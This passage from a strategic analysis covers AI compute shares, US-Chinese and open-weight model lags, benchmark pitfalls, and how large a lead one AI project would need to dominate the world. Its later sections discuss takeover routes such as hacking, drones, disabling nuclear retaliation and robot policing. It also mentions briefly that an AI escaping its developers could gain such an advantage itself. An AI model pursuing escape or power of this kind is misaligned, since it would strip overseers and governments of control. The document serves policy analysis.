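The figures for DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because their parent companies also use chips for advertising, video recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Even so, the largest of the five had only about three times as much compute as the smallest. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, so it had passed Anthropic's level less than five months earlier.

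The gap between countries is much larger. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the American stock has tripled every year, the United States reached China's current level a little under two years ago. Counting chips by location exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Chinese companies also rent chips abroad.

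Total computing power is still growing quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, as Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. A company that buys the newest chips can therefore add AI researchers faster than its raw processing power grows.

The largest AI data centers are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, first at about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee follows with 946, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 ranks first in computing capacity. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months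 since August 2024, and that sites used by several American companies have held it in turn.

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible on its roofs in satellite images, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips it probably contained. They estimated its computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of Colossus 2's. The true figure could be from 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3 to 12 percent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 104,000 in late December 2026, when the next building should open, and 141,000 in early 2028, when another should open.

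China's shortage of chips is much worse than its shortage of data centers. It has more than 24 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds, compared with 56 in the United States, according to Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, each much weaker, and cannot get enough of the fast memory they need. The chip shortage limits how much money can help. The Chinese government has drafted a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centers, but James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, warns that domestic chip production may limit it.

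American export controls help maintain this gap, so Washington could shrink it by loosening them. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Some chips get through despite the controls. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade records consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled through Malaysia. Compute still doesn't spread the way ideas do, because smugglers have to move every chip and each one adds only a little.

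### Whether an economic lead could compound

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* examines whether a leader could pull away economically even if its rivals' models were as good as its own. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which feedback makes an early lead grow and leaves the follower less and less able to catch up. The definition therefore depends on whether the lead is growing, not on how large it is. Britain's lead in machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors both eroded through diffusion, imitation and diminishing returns.

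Suppose a leader earns 20 percent more than its rival, and imitation removes a quarter of that lead, or five percentage points, in a year. The lead shrinks if reinvesting the extra income adds three points, but grows if it adds seven, and the larger lead then provides more income to reinvest.

RAND's model follows a leader and a follower, each with its own AI technology, its own use of AI in the economy and its own hardware. A lead can compound in three ways:

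- In an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up AI research.
- In a development flywheel, widespread use produces data that improve the models, which leads to wider use.
- In a hardware moat, income from AI pays for compute, which brings better models, wider use and more income.

An advantage in hardware can protect the leader even if ideas spread fairly freely, provided that the leader uses its extra income to buy infrastructure faster than its rivals can respond.

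*Decisive Economic Advantage*, the author's summary, reports 4,000 simulations with different assumptions. In between 40 and 60 percent of them, the leader ended up earning at least 100 times as much as the follower, with the gap still growing. An intelligence explosion played a part in 96 percent of those cases. Only 82 of the 4,000 runs produced such a lead through accumulation alone, nearly all of them through the hardware moat. The median time to reach that lead was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion, though some runs took only three, and 14.5 years through accumulation.

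These percentages depend on the ranges the author chose for the assumptions, so they are not probabilities. Different ranges could have produced many more hardware moats or none. The model also has only two blocs, without allies or other countries, and measures income instead of military power. Its most useful result is that money and chips alone seldom produced runaway dominance, and took more than a decade when they did. They matter more when added to a research loop.

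The cause also affects what a follower can do. RAND tested a policy of slowing the leader's research and restricting its capacity to expand, starting when the leader earned five times as much as the follower. The policy prevented runaway dominance in more than 90 percent of the accumulation cases but in only 12 percent of the intelligence explosions. Weak measures generally worked better than strong ones if they were taken earlier.

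### DeepSeek and doing more with less

The main argument against compute as a lasting advantage is that followers find ways to need less of it. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with about 31 million for Meta's largest Llama model a few months earlier. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers, which is faster. The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million covers only that run, not the research and experiments that led to it.

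*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) generalizes from such cases, arguing that greater resources did not give the United States a durable lead in AI capability because methods spread and rivals became more efficient. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

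Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) go further in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, arguing that returns to compute diminish so strongly that even a company whose compute grows exponentially faster than others' will eventually have little advantage. Suppose a project with ten times the compute of another builds a model that makes 11 percent fewer errors. When the smaller project's model makes 100 errors on a test, the larger project's model makes 89. Once both have improved and the smaller project's model makes 10, the larger project's model makes about 9, and few users will notice the difference.

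Their model covers predicting text from a fixed collection, but developers now also improve AI models through practice on tasks. Small differences in accuracy can also matter in long jobs. An AI that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 200 steps in a row about 13 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.5 percent of the time does so about 37 percent of the time. Diminishing returns to a model's quality also do not apply in the same way to the number of copies its owner can run.

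Later evidence from Chinese developers supports both sides. In 2025 SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model and that Western hardware still handled most of the company's output. Despite its efficient methods, DeepSeek still depended on chips. But Chinese developers did not fall far behind. Epoch AI estimated that by October 2026 the best model with freely available weights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it has trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips.

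An efficient method also helps the company with the most chips, if that company can use it. DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers could use them. In the example of the two projects, a tenfold gain in efficiency lets the smaller one train its next model in three months instead of 30, but the larger one then needs only nine days. If the danger or benefit comes from reaching a fixed level of ability, such as being able to find serious flaws in common software, the smaller project has nearly caught up, but it is as far behind as before if the outcome depends on doing more research than an opponent.

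### Compute and the original dispute

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mainly about insights, content and code. Yudkowsky thought a small project with one crucial idea could start a local takeoff, and Hanson replied that ideas are numerous and tend to leak. The need for computing power weakens both positions.

A project that needs a million chips must be large and depend on chipmakers, power companies and investors, much as Hanson expected. Epoch AI can also count its cooling fans in satellite images. A single project with more compute than all others combined would account for so much of the world's spending that it would resemble a coalition of states more than a company. The need for so much compute therefore makes a surprise takeover by an obscure group less likely.

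Differences in computing power also limit how far leaks can close the gap between projects. A rival that copies every idea still falls behind in proportion to its shortage of chips. This matters much more between the United States and China than among American developers, whose computing power is similar enough that a better idea or product can change who leads, as Anthropic's rise showed. If the takeoff is short, each project will have to rely on roughly the chips it had at the start.

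All of this assumes that the best AI will keep needing enormous amounts of compute. If Byrnes is right that something like a single gaming chip could be enough to train a human-level AI, many groups could train one, but the owners of the largest data centers could still run far more copies than anyone else.

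## How far apart AI developers have been

Several groups have measured the gap between AI developers by giving their models the same tests. They compare either the scores or the dates on which each developer reached a given score. In the last quarter of 2026, estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models ranged from 3 to 28 percent. Much of that range comes from differences in the tests.

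### The leading American developers

The lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed often, according to scores that Epoch AI published in the spring of 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro set a record in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beat it in December. OpenAI and Anthropic both released better models on February 5. Google retook the lead two weeks later, and OpenAI passed Google again two weeks after that.

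The next table takes five models released in April 2026 and finds the earlier model that had already scored at least as high.

| Model | Developer | Score | Earlier model with that score | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 | None | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 156.2 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 155.1 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 |
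| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot (China) | 151.6 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 153 |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai (China) | 149.9 | OpenAI's GPT-5 | 243 |

The American companies were within about two months of one another, and their order is uncertain. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.5 Pro, 155.8 to 167.5, includes its estimates for the best Google and Anthropic models.

By December, Anthropic led the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each scored 62, according to Qi (2026), an AI entrepreneur writing on the Chinese news site ifeng.

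### Chinese and open-weight models

Every model that set a record on Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Other studies compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This comparison overlaps with the one between American and Chinese models, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's previous estimate of the lag, from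 October 2025, was three months.

The most recent measurement is in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* For each major open-weight model, Raschka measured the time from when a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded its score to when its weights became public. He used scores from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

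| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 4, 2026) | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo (December 1, 2026) | Amazon | 175 |

A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, although its score was the same on both dates. If a developer releases a model every four months, and each is 64 days behind at release, its lag will range from about two to six months depending on the date of measurement.

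Amazon's Ergo was almost three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though Amazon is an American company with far better access to chips. Developers can therefore trail for reasons other than a shortage of chips.

Journalists more often report the gap as a percentage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a fall from 9 to 2 percent over the thirteen months to early 2025. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent in its 2026 report, according to Caixin Global (2026). Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence found a much larger gap, which had averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year and was 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, the state newspaper China Daily (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026) put it at about 3 percent and called that the lowest on record, although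 Stanford's figure was lower.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these comparisons use publicly available models, but as Raschka points out, a company may have reached the same score earlier with a private one. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. It announced o3 and its test results in December 2024 and released the model nearly four months later.

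Such delays can make the real gap between two developers differ from the gap between their releases. Suppose a Chinese model comes out three months after an equally good American one. If the American company had used its model privately for four months before release, and the Chinese company had used its own for one, the real gap is six months. If both companies waited equally long, the real gap is three months.

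Nobody outside the companies knows how large this correction should be in late 2026. Lorica notes that even METR's staff did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

If American companies hold their models back for longer, Chinese models will seem to catch up in public rankings, because the best American models will be missing from them. A shrinking gap in those rankings could therefore be a sign that American companies are withholding their models for longer.

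### Why the measurements disagree

Kimi K3.1 Pro looks very different from one measure to the next.

| Measure | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, previous version | 4th place | 1st place |
| Intelligence Index, version 5.0.2 | 12th place, 47 points | 65 points |
| Progress Index | 337 points | 368 points |
| Raschka's count on December 3 | 93 days behind | 0 days |

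In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced part of its test set. According to Qi, the company added real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning problems and more private tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. With the new tests, Kimi fell from fourth place to twelfth. It trailed the leader by 28 percent on the revised index but by only 8 percent on the Progress Index.

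The drop in rank exaggerates the change because Artificial Analysis ranks models, not companies, and the whole top ten came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A developer can fall eight places when three competitors each have several models slightly better than its own. The 18-point difference in scores is more informative.

Easy tests can hide a difference of that size. Suppose a test has 90 questions that every good model answers correctly and 10 hard ones, of which the leader gets eight and the follower four. They score 98 and 94, so the follower seems to be about 4 percent behind. If the testers replace the easy questions with more hard ones, and both models do as well on them as on the first ten, the scores become 80 and 40. The follower is now 50 percent behind, although neither model has changed. Researchers call a test saturated when the best models get nearly everything right and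 it can no longer distinguish between them.

Qi thinks the new index is fairer because the abilities that matter in a frontier model are complex programming, working alone for long periods and solving hard scientific problems. Those abilities are also the most relevant to recursive self-improvement. The easier test may be a better guide for a company that wants a translator or a customer service assistant.

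A model can also do well on public tests because its developer trained it on similar problems. Distillation can also raise a model's scores above its general ability. Private tests reduce the advantage, which could explain part of Kimi's fall, but no one has separated this effect from the effect of harder questions.

Developers can also choose tests that flatter their models. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) found that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Kimi K3 third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sets of results broadly agreed, although Moonshot's put Kimi K3 slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

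The 9 and 2 percent figures also depend on a rating scale whose zero point is arbitrary. They come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers and each model gets a rating, as in chess. If the leader has a rating of 1,500 and the follower 1,460, the follower is 2.7 percent behind, and voters prefer the leader about 56 percent of the time. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating would turn the same difference into 8 percent, even though the votes would be the same.

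Counting days avoids this problem but is sensitive to tiny differences in score. GLM-5.1 scored 149.94, just below the 150.00 of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so its lag was eight months. If it had scored a tenth of a point higher, it would have passed GPT-5 and been compared with a model released months later. That difference is well within Epoch AI's margin of error for GLM-5.1, which is several points.

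The lag in months also depends on how points are converted into time. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 8-point gap that Edwards and Emberson found equals about seven months, but they measured a lag of four. Part of the reason is that the best score rises in jumps. The first closed model to beat a follower's score often beats it by a wide margin, so counting the months back to that model gives a shorter lag than dividing the point gap by the average rate.

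Lags also differ by skill. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, about twice the general lag of the best open-weight model by Raschka's count. The lag that matters for a decisive strategic advantage is in the abilities that would give a developer power, and general indexes may not show it.

### Are the gaps growing or shrinking?

The case that the gaps between developers are shrinking rests mostly on how quickly followers have matched each new kind of model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an August 2026 SemiAnalysis article by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents. At the start of each era, a leading company makes an advance and pulls ahead. Others then work out what it did, copy it and catch up. Cloutier and colleagues chose tests typical of each era and ran most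 of them themselves, on the software and hardware in use at the time. They found that the time open models took to catch up with the first closed model halved with each new era.

Three eras allow only two comparisons. The measure also leaves out the leader's later progress. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, roughly matched OpenAI's o1, but OpenAI had announced the much better o3 a month earlier. A follower can match the first model of each era sooner than it did in the previous era and still be as far behind the current best model as before.

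Raschka's figures show a similar trend without relying on eras. The leading Chinese open-weight model was 130 days behind in January 2025, then 95 days with Kimi K3 and 64 with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Qi makes the opposite case. He thinks China caught up through efficient engineering and distillation, and that both now help less. Training agents takes a lot of compute because a model has to practice long tasks repeatedly, and American export controls limit China's supply. OpenAI and Anthropic are also working harder to stop distillation. In September 2026, Anthropic reported further distillation campaigns, larger than those it had described in February, and added new technical barriers. American companies have also adopted Chinese methods for making models cheaper to run.

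Above all, Qi expects recursive self-improvement to let companies with better models do research faster. He sees diffusion to outsiders weakening while the feedback inside the leading companies gets stronger. But he admits there isn't enough evidence yet to say that such a structural gap has formed.

The new Artificial Analysis scores, from version 5.0.2, show a large gap in late 2026, but without earlier models' scores on the same tests, they can't show whether the gap has widened. It might have been even larger a year earlier. The rise from three to four months in Epoch AI's estimates is a better sign of widening because both estimates use the same index, but a single release can shift the lag by more than a month.

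METR's figures could also point to a growing gap among the American companies, because the speed-up was 1.9-fold for Anthropic's models but only 1.4-fold when other developers' models were included. But Bot Mutiny reports that METR also suggested Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case its scores grew less than the figures indicate.

Outside researchers disagree about how much to conclude from the companies' own data. In September 2026, before METR published its assessment, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI discussed the data with Lambert in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (2026). He was most struck that OpenAI researchers' spending on the company's coding agent had doubled every month, although some of that spending may have replaced use of other products that OpenAI did not count. He did not think the published data were strong evidence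 that self-sustaining acceleration was about to begin.

### The same lag at a faster pace

The gap in ability that a lag in months represents depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch AI's index makes it easy to convert one into the other. The next table uses three paces, from slowest to fastest: that of models without step-by-step reasoning, that of the frontier since September 2024, and 1.9 times that frontier pace, in line with METR's estimate for Anthropic.

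| Points gained per year | Gap after a 2-month lag | Gap after a 4-month lag | Gap after a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 14 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 27 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 15.8 |

At the middle pace, a follower seven months behind trails the leader by about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the fastest pace, a follower four months behind trails by slightly more than that gap.

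This changes what the shorter Chinese lags mean. At 14 points a year, R1's 130-day lag equals a 5-point gap in ability. At 27 points a year, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag equals a 4.7-point gap. The lag fell by half, but the gap hardly changed. By December 3, after 93 days, the gap would have been almost 7 points. The calculation is rough, since Raschka used a different index and METR's estimate partly reflects unreleased models, but it shows that followers can match each new model sooner without getting any closer in ability.

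### What each theory predicts

If diffusion is strong, several developers should stay close to one another, the lead should change hands, and lags should get shorter as research speeds up. The record fits this well so far. Companies with very different resources have stayed within months of each other, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each held the lead at some point within a period of about a year.

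The Chinese lag is particularly good evidence of diffusion, because China has had much less compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their AIs were equally good. A rival at that disadvantage with no outside help would fall another 5.7 months behind every year, or 17 months over three years. Instead, the Chinese lag averaged seven months between 2023 and 2025, and Kimi K2.6 was five months behind in April 2026. Chinese developers either learned a great deal from American ones or got far more out of each chip, and probably did both.

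Parrack concludes that theft could wipe out most of the United States' research lead overnight, so until American companies have better security, the country can rely only on its larger stock of chips.

Yudkowsky's theory makes few predictions about this period. In his local scenario, the runner-up can be seven days behind until the leader's feedback loop becomes strong, so he would expect years of small gaps before then. The record counts against one version of his view, in which a small project finds a crucial insight and pulls away before anyone notices. It is much weaker evidence about a large company whose AI takes over its research, because most of the measurements come from before 2026, when people still did nearly all of that work.

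If one company had a growing local advantage, it should eventually keep the lead through several rounds of releases, and its rivals' lags should stop shrinking even as progress sped up. The difference in scores on hard private tests should also grow each year. None of this had clearly happened by December 2026. But the first signs might appear only inside the leading company, in the gap between its best private model and the best model its rivals can buy.

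Past lags also don't show what would happen if the leader stopped. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish what Chinese developers achieve with their own compute, talent and data from what they get through American models, smuggled chips, espionage and returning researchers. A Chinese model three months behind could depend mostly on either. The new barriers to distillation may help show which. If the barriers work and the lag then grows, Chinese developers were relying heavily on American models. If the lag stays at about three months even then, they can probably keep up without copying those models' answers.

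## How large a lead would have to be to dominate everyone else

To gain a DSA, a company with the best AI in the world but no army would have to turn its lead into power that all governments together could not resist, before they caught up or attacked. The size of the lead it needs therefore depends mainly on how long that would take.

### From better AI to power over others

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how people who expect one project to dominate think it would happen. In their view, AI takes over AI research, and the leader's AI becomes far better than anyone else's. The leader uses it to invent weapons, defenses and ways to break into computers. It then disarms its rivals, or threatens to, and makes them close their AI programs. The inventions might include new biological weapons, coordinated swarms of drones, and defenses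 that make nuclear retaliation fail. Most of them would add two slower steps, manufacturing the equipment and moving it within reach of the leader's enemies.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree in their collected posts about how much power an AI would need to dominate everyone else. Hanson measured power by the total capacity to get things done, roughly economic output. Since the world has nearly ten billion people, he reasoned that an AI able to take it over would need about ten billion times the capacity of one person. Yudkowsky was thinking of a single decisive technology. He guessed that once an AI could improve itself strongly, it would need to become only 100 to a million times better to reach nanotechnology. A commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* calls the first kind of advantage a "broad" DSA and the second a "tall" one. A tall DSA could come much sooner, but one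 good countermeasure might end it.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reduce the contest to three lengths of time: the leader's lead, the time it needs to prepare an attack, and the time its rival needs to prepare a defense. The leader wins if its lead is longer than the attack time minus the defense time. The next table applies this rule to three invented cases.

| Attack | Months to prepare it | Months to prepare a defense | Lead needed |
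|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking through flaws nobody else has found | 1 | 3 | Any lead at all |
| A small force of drones | 9 | 6 | More than 3 months |
| A robot army with missile defenses | 48 | 12 | More than 36 months |

If the defense takes longer than the attack, even a one-day lead is enough to dominate. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this may be true of hacking when both sides make little effort, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. But a defender that searches hard enough may find nearly all the flaws. A one-day lead is also enough only if a successful attack permanently disables the rival, which hacking alone seems unlikely to do.

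### Thirty years of technology

Kokotajlo used history to estimate how large a decisive lead would have to be. He borrowed the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90 percent of the time. He believes that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have had that advantage over the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. For example, he thinks the Germany of 1939 could probably have defeated the whole world of 1910.

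His evidence is mostly about weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thinks fighter planes 30 years newer than their opponents could keep winning until they ran out of ammunition. Small, technologically advanced countries also conquered huge empires. He argues that in 1910 any great power could have taken over Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not stood in its way.

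This is why he thought that a 30-year lead would have been decisive in the industrial era, and that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough if progress were 10 to 100 times faster. His later correction about clock-time leads concerned how hard such a lead is to keep, not how large it has to be.

The lead needed to dominate depends heavily on how much faster progress becomes. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leader ends up six months ahead, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of industrial progress. But at 10 to 100 times the industrial pace, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead reaches his 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

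His imaginary wars also leave out the work of building an army. The Germany of 1939 arrives in 1910 with its tanks, aircraft, trained crews and factories, whereas an AI project that gets ahead starts with only the knowledge. HMS *Dreadnought*, which joined the British navy in December 1906, outclassed every older battleship, but Britain had only one. Germany had a similar ship in service by October 1909, when Britain was still replacing its older fleet.

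### The claim that months could be enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a similar argument from the 1991 Gulf War in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops had had time to dig in. The US-led coalition had roughly equal numbers but was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. It won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

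Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could bring an equally large military advantage, because billions of automated scientists might do a century of military research in under a decade. If AI improves itself very rapidly, he thinks a lead of "mere months" could plausibly be decisive, since AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few months.

His case for the shorter lead relies on weapons that need few factories. The first superintelligent AIs might shut down older militaries by hacking, threaten every enemy leader with small drones, or design diseases that attack particular ethnic groups. Hacking fits his claim best, because whoever is ahead can copy a program instantly. But *Against racing to AGI* notes that even when countries with leading hackers have gone to war, few of their cyberattacks have done severe damage. Those attacks were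 the work of human hackers, so the pattern may not hold for AIs that are much better at hacking.

*Against racing to AGI* also questions whether a small lead would be worth much at any level of AI. If capability rises through 30 levels, a project at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Aschenbrenner's lead of months would be enough only if AI climbed many levels in that time. An intelligence explosion could make progress that fast, but the paper replies that such rapid change would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI. If they did, no government would have a DSA, even if its project had won the race.

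This is a good argument against racing, but it does not show that nobody would gain a DSA. An AI that escaped its developers could gain one itself, and Kokotajlo worries more about that than about conquest by people.

Aschenbrenner also wants the leader to be able to delay, perhaps for six months, to do safety work. So even on his account, a lead large enough to win may not leave enough time to do that work first.

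### Factories and armies

Research may speed up far more than manufacturing. Suppose a 30-year advance in military technology consists of 20 years of research and 10 years of building, testing and training. If AI makes the research 100 times as fast but everything else only three times as fast, the advance takes about three and a half years. Kokotajlo's conversion, which applies the same speedup to everything, gives less than four months.

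*Against racing to AGI* cites the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier technologies with many uses and doubt that a country could quickly turn better AI into military dominance. Military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. In 1944, Germany became the first country to use jet fighters and long-range ballistic missiles regularly in combat, but it never had enough of either to change the course of the war.

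Aschenbrenner answers that robots will build more robots, and that the leader's economy might grow by tens of percent a year. If it grows by 30 percent a year and its rival's by 3 percent, the leader's economy will grow by 26 percent relative to the rival's in the first year and about tenfold in ten years. That growth could eventually give the leader overwhelming numbers of weapons, but it does not support the claim about months. Even in the Gulf War, the coalition took more than five months to move existing forces into place before it attacked.

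### Nuclear weapons

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, but a country with a decisive strategic advantage over today's nuclear powers would have to be able to stop them from retaliating. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones to secretly sabotage weapons, and robot factories to make thousands of interceptors for each missile.

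The attacker would need to stop nearly all of its rival's nuclear missiles. Suppose the rival has 400 and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one before launch. On average four survive, and the chance that none does is less than 2 percent. If missile defenses stop 90 percent of the survivors, there is still about one chance in three that at least one gets through. To reduce that to one chance in a hundred, the attacker's strike and defenses together could miss only about one missile in 40,000.

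The calculation assumes each missile survives or fails independently. But an attack on the command system might disable all the missiles at once, and a hidden group of submarines might escape with all of theirs. An attacker could test its sensors and drones separately, but it could not rehearse the whole attack on the real enemy.

A partial advantage could be more dangerous than none. *Against racing to AGI* warns that a government which only suspects that a rival can find its nuclear weapons may keep them ready to launch at very short notice and treat ambiguous signals as the start of an attack. A nuclear war could therefore begin before anyone had a decisive strategic advantage.

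### Winning a war and controlling a country

Armies with superior weapons have often won battles without gaining control of the country. The coalition that defeated Iraq in 1991 left Saddam Hussein in power. In 2003 American-led forces took Baghdad in three weeks but fought insurgents for years. In Afghanistan the Taliban lost the capital within weeks of the first American attacks in 2001, and recaptured it in 2021.

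*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that a country which alone possessed superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. But Hernán Cortés had tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, and smallpox killed many of his opponents, so the conquest is weak evidence for what technology can do alone. It does show that a modest lead can be enough for an invader who exploits divisions among its enemies, and an AI might be very good at exploiting such divisions.

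Future occupiers might also need fewer people. Aschenbrenner describes a dictator with millions of robot police, constant surveillance and nearly perfect lie detectors, who would not need to fear a military coup. If such machines worked, Iraq and Afghanistan would be poor guides to how long conquered people could resist. But the leading project would have to build the machines first, so it would need a longer lead.

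The leader might not have to occupy anyone. According to Amadori and colleagues, Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer its adversaries a deal once it is clearly going to win. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and stay out of their internal affairs, and in return they would accept limits on the technology. This requires less force than conquest, but the other governments would have to trust a promise they could no longer enforce.

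### What rivals can do before the lead matures

During the industrial era, several powers stayed close enough in strength to keep one another in check. Countries that fall behind in AI could also form an alliance, which would not have to match the leader's AI if its combined armies, factories and nuclear weapons were too much for the leader to overcome. Kokotajlo himself rates the Axis powers of 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which gives them about a 15 percent chance of winning.

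Kokotajlo expects countries to have trouble pooling their AI research, and adds that a successful coalition would in effect be another project, which might gain a DSA itself. This is true of a coalition that builds one shared AI under a few people's control. But an alliance whose members keep separate forces could prevent a DSA without being able to dominate anyone.

Rivals can also attack while the leader is still weak. Hanson remarked that the world might have time to destroy an AI that became visible during its takeoff. Yudkowsky's argument relied on secrecy, but in 2026 anyone can buy satellite images of the largest data centers. Rivals would still find it hard to tell what was running inside them.

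Hanson also warned Yudkowsky that many people would see an attempt to build an AI that takes over the world as "an act of war against them", even if its intended values were kind. He compared the situation to a dozen people standing around a ring that makes its wearer all-powerful. If he decided to grab it, he said, the others might well kill him before he reached it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

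Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* summarizes their reasoning. A state that builds superintelligence will either control it, which endangers its rivals, or lose control of it, which endangers everyone. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project, and the threat of sabotage alone might be enough to stop it.

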